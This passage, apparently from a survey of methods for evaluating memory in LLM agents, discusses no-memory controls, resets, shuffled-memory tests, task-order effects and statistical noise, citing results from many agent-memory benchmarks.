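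The choice of control may matter a lot on Cohort Studies. Five of the systems use GPT-5.4, and their no-memory totals range from 0.376 for ACE to 1.376 for the notepad. Some of the difference may come from the software around the model, but the range is wider than any gain on that stream. ACE's gain is 0.383 ± 0.127 against its own control, but it would be −0.235 against the plain prompt's control of 0.994.

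The fixed reference is also a single run, so chance variation in that run affects every normalised reward. If ACE's control had supplied the reference on Cohort Studies, the overall reward of the notepad system with Sonnet 4.6 would have been 9.9% instead of 3.5%. With the GPT-5.4 notepad's control, it would have been −2.7%. Running each control five times, as with the stateful agents, would reduce this uncertainty and make it possible to report what remains.

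## What a gain over the control can be credited to

A gain over the no-memory control is evidence that something in the stateful run helped. We can credit the gain to experience only if the two runs are otherwise alike, which is rarely the case because memory software usually adds its own text and computation. In the ten-task example, these additions could explain agent C's gain of 13 points on task 1.

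A simple precaution is to keep the memory software running in the control but empty its memory. If C's 13 points come from the software's instructions, the control then gains the same 13 points, and C's gain over it falls to zero on every task. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* goes further and recommends giving both runs the same model, tools, prompt length, retrieval budget and computation. It also proposes several extra controls, which the table lists along with shuffled memory.

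| Rival explanation | Control that tests it |
|---|---|
| More text in the prompt | Irrelevant or shuffled memory of the same length |
| More computation or more attempts | No memory, but an equal budget of tokens or attempts |
| A fixed body of useful knowledge | A collection of documents that the agent can search but that never changes |
| Simply keeping everything | The full history in the prompt |
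| Leaked answers | A stream without near-duplicate tasks, and feedback that hides the answers |

The survey argues for its extra controls without trying most of them, but other studies have run some.

### What a reset has to clear

Resetting is easiest when memory is a set of notes, because evaluators can delete them before each task. The survey points out that evaluators can also switch off only the writing or only the reading. An agent that reads but can't write has a fixed memory, so comparing it with the normal agent measures the value of new entries. An agent that writes but can't read is a useful control because summarizing a task might help an agent finish it, even if it never sees the summary again.

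Leaks are easy to miss. In the survey's own test of Mem0, the system kept writing memories while it answered the 50 test questions. Its score therefore differed slightly from the reset version's before it had seen any training dialogues.

If the agent keeps one long conversation, everything in it can affect the next task, so a reset has to start a new one. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of reset to test agents that solve machine-learning problems. The reset agents began each problem with a new conversation and an empty folder, while the stateful agents kept the old transcript, code and results. The gain therefore measures the combined effect of keeping all three. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed that a forecasting problem resembled the previous one and reused the whole program from that problem. Its first solution had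 a lower error than the reset agent's final one (0.53 against 0.60), but this doesn't show whether it had learned anything about forecasting beyond which program to run.

Files and records in the environment are harder to deal with, because later tasks may need them. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 job-like tasks, each made up of five assignments that the agent must pass in order. The simulated email, file-sharing and coding applications keep their data between assignments and reset for each new task. Wiping the data between assignments would change the work. In this benchmark, application records count as part of the environment, while notes and skills count as part of the agent. A fair control would have no saved notes but the same records as the agent with memory. Evaluators can set this up by starting an agent at any assignment with the earlier files already prepared. Without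 those prepared files, an agent could leave itself advice in a draft email, which would survive a reset of its notes.

If an agent learns by changing its weights, evaluators can load a saved copy of the original weights before each task, since there is no memory store to empty. Small learned components outside the language model also need to be reset. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes MemCon, a system that learns when to search its memory and saves what it has learned in a separate file. If evaluators deleted the memories but not that file, the agent would still benefit from experience.

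### Memory from unrelated tasks

Memory usually makes prompts longer. With GPT-4.1-mini, Jiang and colleagues report an average of 29,000 input tokens per task without memory and 41,000 with G-Memory, which stores past attempts and insights in a graph. The extra text doesn't always help. With Claude Sonnet 4 in the same agent software, six of the ten memory systems they tried scored below the no-memory control. When a memory system does beat the control, evaluators should check whether the memory's contents make any difference, since the longer prompt alone could explain the gain.

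Qin and colleagues ran this check. Their main test gave five agents streams of three to five problems, with 30 minutes per problem. They excluded the first problem in each stream because the agents had no experience yet. On the other 32 problems, keeping everything raised Sonnet 4.6's average final score by 7.6 points out of 100 and changed the other four agents' scores by less than a point.

They then tried four of the models on a single stream of energy forecasts. Each problem started a fresh conversation, and only "insight cards", short summaries that agents had written about earlier experiments, could carry over. Agents received cards from earlier problems in the same stream (matched memory), cards from other streams (shuffled memory), or no cards. The table gives the differences in average final score over four problems. The shuffled figures for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol are calculated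 from the other two columns.

| Model | Matched minus none | Shuffled minus none | Matched minus shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.2 | −0.8 | +1.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +0.3 | +3.5 | −3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +14.7 | +14.9 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +5.0 | +4.8 | +0.2 |

Matched memory gave Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, the two strongest models, almost no gain over no memory. They had less room to improve, since they also had the highest scores without memory in the main test. The two older models scored 14.7 and 5.0 points higher with matched memory than with none, but cards from other streams helped them just as much. Comparing matched memory only with no memory would therefore wrongly credit those gains to experience of these problems.

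The cards may have helped through their content, not only as filler. The shuffled cards that Qin and colleagues describe came from other forecasting problems, about weekly health figures and daily exchange rates. They could have included good general advice on forecasting or on how to submit valid work. In the main test, keeping everything cut Sonnet 4.6's failure rate from 31% to 8%, so Sonnet may have learned something useful on any stream. To find out, we would need another control, with cards of the same length about something other than machine learning.

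These differences could also be due to luck, because there were only four problems and apparently one run per condition. Sonnet's gains of 14.7 and 14.9 are both measured against the same no-memory scores, so one bad result there would raise both. Matched cards lowered GPT-5.6-Sol's average by 3.2 points compared with shuffled ones, but the median difference was only 0.2, so one or two problems account for nearly all of the drop.

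Relevant cards did affect how some agents began. On a solar power problem, they helped an agent reach an error of 0.54 on its first attempt, against 1.41 with shuffled cards. By the end the errors were much closer, at 0.41 and 0.48. On another problem, matched cards led Sonnet 4.6 to stick to a weaker type of model. It finished with an error of 0.59, against 0.54 both with shuffled cards and with none. (Qin and colleagues chose these cases because they were easy to interpret, so they may not be typical.)

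Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *COUNTERMEM*, got a very different result from shuffling. Their system, also called COUNTERMEM, stores tested corrections. When an action fails, the system tries up to four small edits from a copy of the same starting point and checks each one automatically. If an edit does better, the system saves it with the conditions for reusing it. For example, it might save the change from "over 18" to "18 or over" in a database query, for use when the question asks for "at least" some number. On later tasks, a small trained network called the selector decides whether to show the agent one of these records. Pu and colleagues stopped updating the memory and the selector before testing the system on new tasks.

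They tried the system with two standard agent designs: ReAct, which acts and responds to the results, and Reflexion, which also writes reflections on its earlier attempts. With the model gpt-oss-120b, matched records raised the average score by 18.5 points for ReAct and 8.2 for Reflexion. Records picked at random raised it by 0.6 and 0.4, and shuffled records lowered it by 1.1 and 0.9, so extra text explains almost none of the gain from matched records.

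One likely reason for the difference is that a COUNTERMEM record is a specific correction, which is useless at best on the wrong problem, while an insight card can contain general advice. Shuffled records made the agent's action worse 0.17 times per record, compared with 0.03 for matched ones, and this harm could hide a small benefit from having more text. The stored conditions also matter because a correction can be applied to the wrong problem. On tasks designed to resemble old ones but need a different answer, removing the conditions raised the share of harmful uses from 12% to 34%.

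### More computation and more attempts

An agent with memory may also do better because it does more work on each task. Pu and colleagues tested this with a control called best-of-N, which has no memory but produces several candidates (here five) and picks one. The scores below are averages over mathematics, coding, database queries and logic problems. The last column gives the tokens used by the three versions, in the same order.

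| Model and agent | No memory | Best of five | COUNTERMEM | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, ReAct | 39.0 | 37.5 | 57.5 | 6.0 / 9.4 / 4.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Reflexion | 47.8 | 42.4 | 56.0 | 5.2 / 10.0 / 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ReAct | 43.0 | 40.5 | 56.0 | 5.0 / 9.6 / 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Reflexion | 51.5 | 55.7 | 71.9 | 4.3 / 8.2 / 3.4 |

COUNTERMEM scored highest in every row, with less than half the tokens of best-of-five. It also used fewer tokens than the agent without memory, so heavier use of the language model during these runs can't explain its lead. (The totals leave out the cost of training the selector.)

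But best-of-five is a weak control here, because it did worse than the plain agent in three of the four rows. Pu and colleagues had a language model choose among the five candidates without running the automatic checks, and the model seems to have chosen badly. The comparison therefore doesn't show what the same extra computation could achieve if used well.

In another, more informative experiment, they let the agent use the automatic checks to test alternative actions on the current task, but saved no corrections for later tasks. With gpt-oss-120b, this raised scores by 7.1 points for ReAct and 3.4 for Reflexion, about two-fifths of the gains from the full system. The other three-fifths appeared only when the system also saved its corrections.

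Pu and colleagues also compared memory systems on an equal budget of 6 million tokens. COUNTERMEM averaged 63.5, and a version of ReasoningBank that learned from extra attempts averaged 55.7. This is evidence that COUNTERMEM's way of storing experience is better than ReasoningBank's. The comparison included no agent without memory, so it does little to separate the effect of memory from the effect of computation.

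Qin and colleagues gave their stateful and reset agents equal time instead. Besides the final score, they averaged the score of the best solution so far over the 30 minutes, which rewards finding good solutions early. By this measure, memory helped all five agents, by between 3.0 and 21.3 points. When they compared the runs attempt by attempt instead of minute by minute, only Sonnet 4.6 still showed a clear gain, of 6.5 points. The other four agents' gains ranged from −0.5 to 1.7. So for most agents, the main benefit was reaching a first valid solution sooner. Kimi K3 took an average of 9.5 minutes to reach one with memory and 18.7 without. Four of the five agents made fewer valid attempts with memory, so extra attempts don't explain the benefit.

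In *Continual Learning Exam*, all 17 systems can submit each assignment once in the first trial and twice in the second. After a failed first submission in the second trial, every system gets feedback that names the category of requirement the work failed, but not the specific requirement or the right answer. The systems are therefore comparable in attempts and feedback, but not in computation. In the second trial, Claude Sonnet 5 used 1,009 million tokens and GPT-5.6-Terra used 135 million.

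The median system completed 5.3 percentage points more assignments in the second trial than in the first, and Sonnet 5 went from 27.0% to 40.2%. Some of this gain may have come from causes other than learning from feedback. A second attempt can succeed without feedback, and because passing one assignment unlocks the next, a single successful retry can add up to five passes. The benchmark's designers acknowledge that the comparison measures feedback and revision together. They say that crediting a gain to retained knowledge would require a run that resets the agent before each task but keeps the feedback and budgets the same, and they don't report one. Giving agents a second attempt without feedback would separate the effect of feedback from that of revision.

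### Fixed knowledge and full histories

Some of the information that a memory system supplies may come from its designers. MemCon, for example, has a hand-written rule for household tasks with two objects, which tells the agent to finish with the first before starting on the second. The agent doesn't need any experience to benefit from this rule, and the no-memory control never sees it. (In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the rule added at most 2.3 points.)

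Static retrieval controls for this by letting the agent search a fixed collection of documents. If the collection contains everything the memory system started with, any lead the system has over this control has to come from elsewhere, such as the stream. The fixed worked examples in StreamBench's diagnosis tasks are a simple version of this control. "Static" doesn't always mean a fixed collection, however. Jiang and colleagues use the word for a memory that has fixed search rules but continues to grow.

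The full-history control tests a different claim, that the memory system's way of selecting and organising memories improves the score. An agent that does better by rereading everything it has done is also learning from experience. If a memory system only ties with full history, as Mem0 did in Continual Learning Bench, the agent may still have learned, but the selection and organisation added nothing to the score. The system could still be worth using if it is cheaper. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends allowing the memory system and the full-history control the same amount of text. If the memory system then scores higher, the gain should be credited to how it selects or organises its memories.

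### Leaked answers

An agent may also do better because its memory contains the answer. The survey distinguishes between repeating the same task or a near-duplicate, solving a new variant, and applying a shared method to a different kind of task. Copying an old answer works only on repeats, but a few repeats can raise the average considerably. If memory adds 80 points on each of 25 repeated tasks and nothing on 75 others, the average gain over all 100 is 20 points. Without the repeats, the average gain is zero.

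To guard against leaks, Pu and colleagues used 60 database-query tasks to build the memory and 40 to test it, and removed any that appeared in both sets. In another version, they also kept the databases separate. The agent could never see a record again on the task that produced it, and the feedback showed only whether its query was right, not the correct query. Qin and colleagues withheld test scores until the end of each run. They also gave well-known datasets neutral names, so that agents couldn't recognise them and apply a solution they already knew from training.

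### When the cause matters

Someone who only wants the work done may not care what a gain is credited to. If cards from unrelated tasks raise Sonnet 4.6's score by 14.9 points, those points are as useful to that person as any others.

This is a good reply when someone is deciding whether to switch on a particular memory system for work like that in the test. A plain no-memory control is enough for that decision, provided the comparison counts costs and the tasks that memory spoils. With G-Memory, for example, GPT-4.1-mini's average success rate rose from 35.4% to 39.0%, but its input tokens rose by about 40%. In 600 paired runs, agents with COUNTERMEM had 94 more successes than the same agents without memory. But of the 120 tasks that involved formally verified programs, 17 succeeded only with memory and 11 only without it. Luck alone would produce some of both, but a user for whom a new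 failure would do serious harm might reasonably leave memory off.

The cause of a gain matters more when something simpler might give the same benefit. If a fixed set of cards works as well as a growing memory, a company can put those cards in every prompt and avoid storing its customers' data. It would also avoid the risk, raised by Qin and colleagues, that wrong or malicious content saved during one task could affect many later ones. If memory helps by saving time, giving the agent more time may work as well. When Qin and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Sol 15, 30 or 60 minutes per problem on one stream, memory's advantage in the final score shrank as the limit rose. Their results suggest that memory is worth keeping when time or computation is scarce.

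Whether a gain will last or grow also depends on its cause, which matters to a company that tests an agent for two weeks and plans to use it for a year. A gain from copied answers will disappear when the questions change. A gain from extra computation should stay about the same as long as the work stays similar. Only accumulated experience gives the company a reason to expect a larger gain after a year than after two weeks, and even that gain can turn into a loss if the memory deteriorates.

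## Task order and chance

A fair comparison can give a different gain when it is repeated with the same agent and tasks, because the task order may change or chance may affect the results differently. Both usually matter more for the agent with memory than for its control, because memory carries the effects of early tasks into later ones.

### The same tasks, sorted

In the ten-task example, the no-memory control learns nothing, but sorting the tasks by its scores changes its curve completely.

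| Order of tasks | Running mean after task 1 | After task 5 | After task 10 | AAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 46 | 46 | 46.6 |
| Hardest first | 30 | 38 | 46 | 38.1 |
| Easiest first | 60 | 54 | 46 | 53.4 |

When the hardest tasks come first, the running mean rises from 30 to 46, which looks like steady learning. The AAS differs by 15 points between the two sorted orders, more than memory adds to any of the three agents' average scores.

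Real benchmarks can also come sorted by difficulty. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) plots the success rate of a no-memory agent on web-browsing tasks in their default order. In two of the three plots, the rate starts at around 75% and drops below 40% after task 150, perhaps because the task writers began with simple ones. An agent could learn a lot from tasks in this order and its success rate could still fall.

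Subtracting the control's scores doesn't fully correct for task order, because memory may help more with hard tasks than with easy ones. In *EvoMemBench* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 52.1 on easy tasks without memory and 50.0 with the best memory system. On hard tasks it scored 0.0 without memory and 13.0 with the best system. Suppose a memory that never changes lowers scores by 2 points on every easy task and raises them by 13 on every hard one. If 50 easy tasks come first and 50 hard ones follow, the cumulative gain line falls for the first half and then climbs, as if the agent had started to learn. In the reverse order, the benefit seems to wear off. One way to check for this is to compare early and late gains only on tasks where the control scores about the same.

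### Different orders, different memories

A new order also changes what the agent has in memory when it reaches each task. Ye and colleagues tested this with ReasoningBank and with Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), which saves step-by-step procedures from successful attempts. On WebArena, their agent succeeded on 54.8% of tasks without memory. In the default order, ReasoningBank raised this by 1.5 points and AWM lowered it by 0.7. In one shuffled order, the agent scored only 49.8% with ReasoningBank and 49.1% with AWM. (If some tasks leave changes on the websites, a new order could also lower a no-memory agent's score, so a strict comparison needs a control run in each order.)

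Ye and colleagues think the default order helps because it works as a curriculum, with easy tasks first. They also found bad advice in the memories. The agent could use only a web browser, but its notes repeatedly included advice to send requests directly to the websites' software. Giving the memory-writing model better information about the environment and the grading recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling, and the rest remains unexplained.

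The best task order depends on the system. *LifeMem* (2026) describes a memory system that scored 44.1 with similar tasks grouped together and 39.6 in random order. Holding back new experiences until there were five of the same kind recovered 45% of the difference. But Li and colleagues found the opposite on ALFWorld, using a memory that helps a small model predict what happens next. Accuracy with the full memory was 38.0% with similar tasks grouped and 42.4% with tasks shuffled, perhaps because varied early examples are more useful later.

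Task order can change which method ranks first. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports an experiment that changed only the order of five learning tasks, keeping the tasks themselves, the test tasks and the random seeds fixed. A different method came first in each of three orders. One of the methods, SkillOpt, repeatedly revises a set of written skills, so each edit affects whether it accepts the next. It accepted four edits in one order, three in another and two in the third. Runs with the same seeds can still differ, so some of the changes in ranking may be due to chance.

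### Helpful and interfering histories

In *PATH-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose task histories that should help or hurt an agent, rather than shuffling tasks. They first tested four agents on 50 tasks from LifelongAgentBench, in two orders with three seeds each. Clin, an agent that stores rules about causes and effects, ranked first in one order and last in the other.

To build the benchmark, the researchers first measured which tasks help with which others. They showed a language model one task as an example and checked whether this raised or lowered its score on another. They did this for all 14,280 ordered pairs of 120 programming tasks and took a majority vote among three models. They then picked one task as a probe, which the agent attempts repeatedly without updating its memory. In each sequence, the agent worked through five helpful tasks as a warm-up and then 100 more.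 About 70% of those 100 tasks were helpful for the probe in 50 of the sequences, and about 70% were harmful in another 50. They ran each sequence five times.

After mostly harmful histories, all eight agents scored lower on the probe than they did right after the warm-up. An agent that only retrieves similar past attempts lost 14 points. Even after mostly helpful histories, five of the eight scored lower than they did right after the warm-up.

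These histories differ in content as well as order. A shorter experiment comes closer to isolating order, because agents met five helpful and five harmful tasks in one order or the other. Seven of the eight agents recovered by the last probe when the harmful tasks came first, while five of the eight lost part of their gains when the helpful tasks came first. The most recent tasks therefore seem to matter most, at least in programming. On a second set of tasks, which involved tool use, average probe scores stayed within about 5 points of the post-warm-up level, and harmful histories weren't consistently worse.

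An average over the whole stream hides nearly all of this. On the programming tasks, each agent's mean gain over the no-memory model differs by at most 1.2 points between the helpful and harmful histories. This makes sense, because Yang and colleagues chose the histories to help or harm the probe, and most tasks in the stream aren't the probe. An agent can therefore have a steady average gain despite a large loss on a particular kind of task.

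The forgetting measure counts only falls below the post-warm-up score, and the improvement measure counts only rises above it, so chance alone makes both positive. After harmful histories, the agent AutoSkill shows 7.9 points of forgetting and 7.4 points of improvement, which nearly cancel out.

### Streams with nothing to reuse

If a stream's tasks have nothing in common, even a perfect memory will produce zero gain. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares streams built so that later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones with "naive" streams, which don't guarantee anything to reuse. Good memory designs were hard to tell from bad ones on the naive streams, where memory often helped only a little and sometimes did harm. The constructed streams showed the difference more clearly.

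A zero gain on a naive stream therefore doesn't show that the agent can't learn. An evaluator can check whether memory could help on that stream by giving the agent the best notes they can write for the later tasks. If even those notes don't raise its scores, the stream can't test its memory. A large gain on a constructed stream could overstate the benefit of memory in ordinary work, which may offer much less to reuse.

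The agent may also never open its memory. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), an agent scored about the same with a revised memory package as with the original. According to the logs, it hadn't used the revised package on any of the 86 test tasks, though the result had first looked like diminishing returns.

Mixing different kinds of tasks can also change the result. In *AgentStream*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) took 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks. The agent either kept a separate memory for each benchmark or used one memory for a shuffled mixture of all six. GPT-5.4 averaged 45.8% without memory. With the memory system A-Mem, it averaged 47.7% with separate memories and 50.4% with the mixture.

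The whole increase comes from the customer-service tasks, so it is weak evidence that variety helps. A-Mem's score on those tasks rose from 50% to 76%, with margins of ±36 and ±22 points over three shuffled orders. On the other five benchmarks, mixing lowered A-Mem's average from 47.2% to 45.3%.

### What shuffling fixes and what it destroys

Averaging a curve over many random orders deals with uneven difficulty, because each position then gets a similar mix of easy and hard tasks. In the ten-task example, the control's score at any one position varies between orders with a standard deviation of about 10 points. Averaging over 20 random orders reduces this to 2.3 points. Rotating the stream works even better here. If the second run starts at task 2 and ends with task 1, the third starts at task 3, and so on, ten runs put every task in every position exactly once. The control's average curve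 is then a flat line at 46. (Rotation keeps most of the same neighbours together, so random orders are better for breaking up bursts of similar tasks.)

But in some tasks the order matters. Among the benchmarks that Qin and colleagues list, FutureSim asks agents to forecast world events from news that arrives in date order, and SWE-Bench-CL arranges each project's software issues in a sequence. Shuffling could let the agent read next week's news before forecasting it, or see code that already contains the fix. If the tables in a database stream change halfway through, shuffling would mix old and new tables from the start, so the agent would never face the change that puts its notes out of date.

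For such streams, it is better to keep the order and vary the software project or the starting date. Evaluators can also shuffle within each phase, as Asawa and colleagues did where they could. When a task is made of dependent steps, evaluators cannot shuffle the steps, but they can analyse each one separately. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) does this by comparing runs with and without memory at each step, using 120 matched pairs of model and task per step, and finds that the effect of memory depends on the step.

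### How luck can look like learning

Suppose that memory has no effect at all, and that each gain is pure luck with a standard deviation of 15 points, independent of the others. (These figures are illustrative.) The variances add up, so after 100 tasks the cumulative gain has a standard deviation of

15 × √100 = 150

A final total of 100 or 200 would not be unusual. About one such run in twenty would end more than 294 points above or below zero. Of LLMA-Mem's two totals with DeepSeek after 100 tasks, 167.0 would fall within that limit and 321.8 would exceed it, though the real variation in its gains may be larger or smaller than assumed.

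The shape of the line is also misleading. Most people expect a line made of luck to keep crossing zero. But a total that has drifted up to 100 needs 100 points of bad luck to get back, which can take a long time. For a long stream, the arcsine law from probability theory gives the chance that such a line spends no more than a share x of the stream above zero:

(2/π) × arcsin(√x)

A pure-noise line has a 20.5% chance of spending no more than a tenth of the stream above zero, and the same chance of spending no more than a tenth below it. So about 41% of pure-noise lines stay on one side of zero for at least 90% of the stream.

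A line that stays above zero after each of 100 tasks is rarer, at about 5.6%. But if memory has no effect, a paper that plots twelve separate comparisons still has about a 50% chance of including at least one such line. A line that stays positive throughout is therefore weak evidence that memory helps, and even weaker evidence that the agent keeps learning.

For pass-or-fail tasks, the final result can be tested using only the tasks that one run passes and the other fails, since the rest contribute nothing to the difference. If memory has no effect, each of these tasks is equally likely to favour either run. With 30 such tasks (again an illustrative number), the net lead has a standard deviation of √30, or about 5.5 tasks, so a lead under about 11 is within chance at the 95% level. A split of 20 to 10 in favour of memory could therefore be luck, while 21 to 9 just passes the test.

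Statisticians call this McNemar's test. By this standard, COUNTERMEM's 17 wins and 11 losses on formally verified programs are well within chance.

However, the test assumes that the tasks are independent, and in a stateful run they aren't. Li and colleagues applied it to every step of every task and got p < 0.001 on all six benchmarks. Many of those steps depended on the same memory, so the p-values are probably too small. More reassuringly, their best memory version beat the control on every benchmark in all three task orders they tried.

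### Why whole runs need repeating

A lucky success on task 3 may leave the agent with a helpful note, and an unlucky failure may leave it with a misleading rule. That same note or rule then affects the agent's results on tasks 4 to 100.

Suppose these early accidents shift the average gain of a whole run with a standard deviation of 2 points. Over 100 tasks, they contribute a standard deviation of 200 to the cumulative gain. Independent luck contributes 150, so the combined standard deviation is √(150² + 200²) = 250. The independent part grows with the square root of the number of tasks, but the shared part grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Averaging out the shared part therefore requires more runs rather than a longer stream.

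Agents' scores vary from run to run even without memory. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, gave 500 software issues to several coding agents, ten times each. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. Runs still varied when the agents always chose the most probable next word, which should in theory make them identical. In one example, two runs reasoned in exactly the same words until one decided to "search" for some code and the other to "check" it. That difference led them to different commands, and only one run succeeded.

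Memory tends to increase this variation. Ye and colleagues ran each of their agents three times in the same order on twelve sets of web tasks. The standard deviation was higher with memory than without it in 17 of 24 comparisons. On the map tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 2.8 points without memory and 8.3 with ReasoningBank. Three runs estimate the spread on any one set only roughly. Pooling all twelve sets, and correcting for the small number of runs, gives a typical standard deviation of 1.9 points without memory, 2.4 with AWM and 3.2 with ReasoningBank.

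Based on the pooled figures for ReasoningBank and its control, an evaluator would need about 27 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points, and about five of each for a gain of 5 points. In Ye and colleagues' three runs, ReasoningBank's average gain of 1.5 points wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.23), which is consistent with these estimates.

Some comparisons need even more runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, with 52 runs for each of six pairings of agent and model. Runs of the same pairing typically varied more than the six averages did. With three runs per pairing, comparisons put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that detecting the differences they saw would take between 39 and 113 runs per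 agent.

Language-model graders add some noise of their own. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), regrading the same finished attempts three times gave standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.95 points for two models, similar to the variation between complete runs (0.7 and 1.2 points).

The control needs repeating too, although Continual Learning Bench ran it only once. Yan and colleagues also seem to have run theirs only once, because five of their six no-memory scores with GPT-5.4 correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 50 and none has an error margin.

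### A workable analysis

If the tasks can be shuffled, an evaluator can reasonably draw ten random orders and run the agent on each order once with memory and once without. The evaluator then calculates the gain on each task by subtracting the no-memory score from the memory score, and summarizes each pair of runs with a statistic chosen in advance. The mean gain shows whether memory helps. The mean gain in the second half of the stream minus the mean gain in the first shows whether the benefit grows.

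This gives ten values instead of a thousand that depend on one another. Suppose the ten mean gains average 3 points, with a standard deviation of 4. The standard error is 4/√10, or 1.26. For ten values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.26 instead of the usual 1.96, so the interval runs from 0.1 to 5.9 points. This is fairly good evidence that memory helps on these tasks, but the size of the gain is still very uncertain.

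Resampling can produce a band around the whole cumulative gain curve. The evaluator draws ten pairs of runs at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and averages their curves. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the averages at each point form the band. Each draw must take whole pairs, because drawing individual tasks would treat the tasks within a run as independent. With only ten pairs, the band is nearly a fifth too narrow.

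Using a new order for each run gives a better estimate of the average gain than repeating one order, but it mixes the effects of order and luck. To separate them, the evaluator can repeat two or three of the orders several times. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) reports a memory system's results on 600 household tasks in four shuffled orders, each run once. Success ranged from 57.5% to 63.8%, and we can't tell how much of that range is due to order rather than luck. All four runs beat a simpler agent's 56.2%, but the 95% interval for their average is 56.4% to 65.8%, which barely excludes the simpler agent's score, and that score is also somewhat uncertain.

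None of this accounts for the choice of tasks. A claim about agents in general needs several task streams, and *mini-psych-agent* (2026) is a good example. It tested memory on 17 decision-making tasks from psychology, with five seeds each, and matched the runs with and without memory by seed. Memory raised the share of optimal decisions by 7.5 percentage points on average (interval 3.0 to 12.3), and raised it on 14 of the 17 tasks.

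Ten pairs of runs on a 100-task stream take 2,000 attempts, which may be too expensive. If nothing carries over between the control's tasks, their order can't affect its results, so the evaluator can average three or four control runs and compare every stateful run with that average. Running one long stream to save money is riskier. Ten streams of 100 tasks usually estimate the average gain much better than one stream of 1,000, although they can't show what happens to the memory after task 100.

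## Slopes, repeated probes and held-out tasks

The mean gain over a no-memory control doesn't show whether memory helped more as experience accumulated, whether the agent can still do old tasks, or whether its memory helps on new ones. An evaluator can check the first by comparing early and late gains in the existing scores. The other two require extra tests in which the agent attempts selected old or new tasks without updating its memory.

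### Late-minus-early gain and slope

The late-minus-early gain is the mean gain at the end of a stream minus the mean gain at the beginning. The comparison of halves used earlier is the simplest version. The slope uses the position of every task, and comes from fitting a straight line to the gains by least squares:

slope = sum of (t − average t) × (g_t − average gain) / sum of (t − average t)²

In the ten-task example, both measures separate the three agents.

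| | Agent A (improving) | Agent B (fading) | Agent C (constant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gain, tasks 1–5 | 4 | 22 | 13 |
| Mean gain, tasks 6–10 | 22 | 4 | 13 |
| Late-minus-early gain | +18 | −18 | 0 |
| Slope (points per task) | +3.7 | −3.7 | 0 |

Growth is harder to measure than the mean gain. If the gains have independent noise with standard deviation σ, the mean gain over T tasks has a standard error of σ/√T. The difference between the two halves' mean gains has a standard error of 2σ/√T, because each half has only T/2 tasks and the noise in both halves adds to the error. An evaluator therefore needs four times as many runs to measure growth as precisely as the mean gain.

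If the gain grows at a steady rate, a fitted slope makes the best use of the data. Comparing the first and second halves needs a third more data than the slope for the same precision. Comparing the first and last thirds needs only an eighth more and is easier to explain than a fitted line.

Both measures undervalue an agent that learns quickly. Suppose the gain jumps from 0 to 30 after the second of 100 tasks and stays there. The late-minus-early gain is then only 1.2. A plot of the cumulative gain would show the bend at task 2, so it's worth looking at as well.

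### Games with hidden rules

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of measure in *Learn2Play Bench*, a set of 20 text games they wrote for the purpose. The rules are hidden and often counterintuitive. In one game, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch rather than by working hard. Agents can't have learned these rules in training, so they have to discover them by playing.

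An agent plays each game five times in a row, or ten times for the five hardest games, and may keep a memory between plays. It then repeats the whole sequence twice more from scratch. Ten games stay the same on every play, while the other ten change the characters, objects or layout each time but keep the underlying rules. Scores are percentages of a reference score, which is usually the best possible.

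The benchmark reports the best score, the mean score, the slope and the late-minus-early difference, which compares the last two plays with the first two, or the last three with the first three in the longer games. The slope and the late-minus-early difference use raw scores, unlike the measures above, which use gains over a control. OpenCode, in the table below, is a coding agent that can save notes in files.

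| Model and memory | Best | Mean | Late minus early | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 | +5.22 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 | +6.30 |
| Kimi K3, full history | 63.3 | 48.0 | +16.9 | +4.69 |
| Kimi K3, EvoTest | 62.4 | 48.0 | +1.8 | +1.01 |
| Kimi K3, no memory | 54.7 | 31.9 | +0.3 | +0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5, full history | 60.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 | +2.87 |
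| Claude Opus 5, no memory | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 | −1.08 |

Of the models tested in OpenCode, Opus 5.5 had the highest mean score and Qwen 3.8 Max improved the most. But Qwen improved by only 2.2 points more than Opus, with a standard error of about 3.4, so the two may well learn equally fast.

The two Kimi K3 agents with memory make a clearer contrast. Both average 48.0, but the one that rereads its full history improves by 16.9 points, and the one with EvoTest improves by 1.8. EvoTest rewrites a guiding prompt and a small program after each play. It adds 16 points to the no-memory agent's mean but almost nothing to its improvement, much like agent C. (The "early" plays include the second one, so a jump straight after the first play would be partly hidden.)

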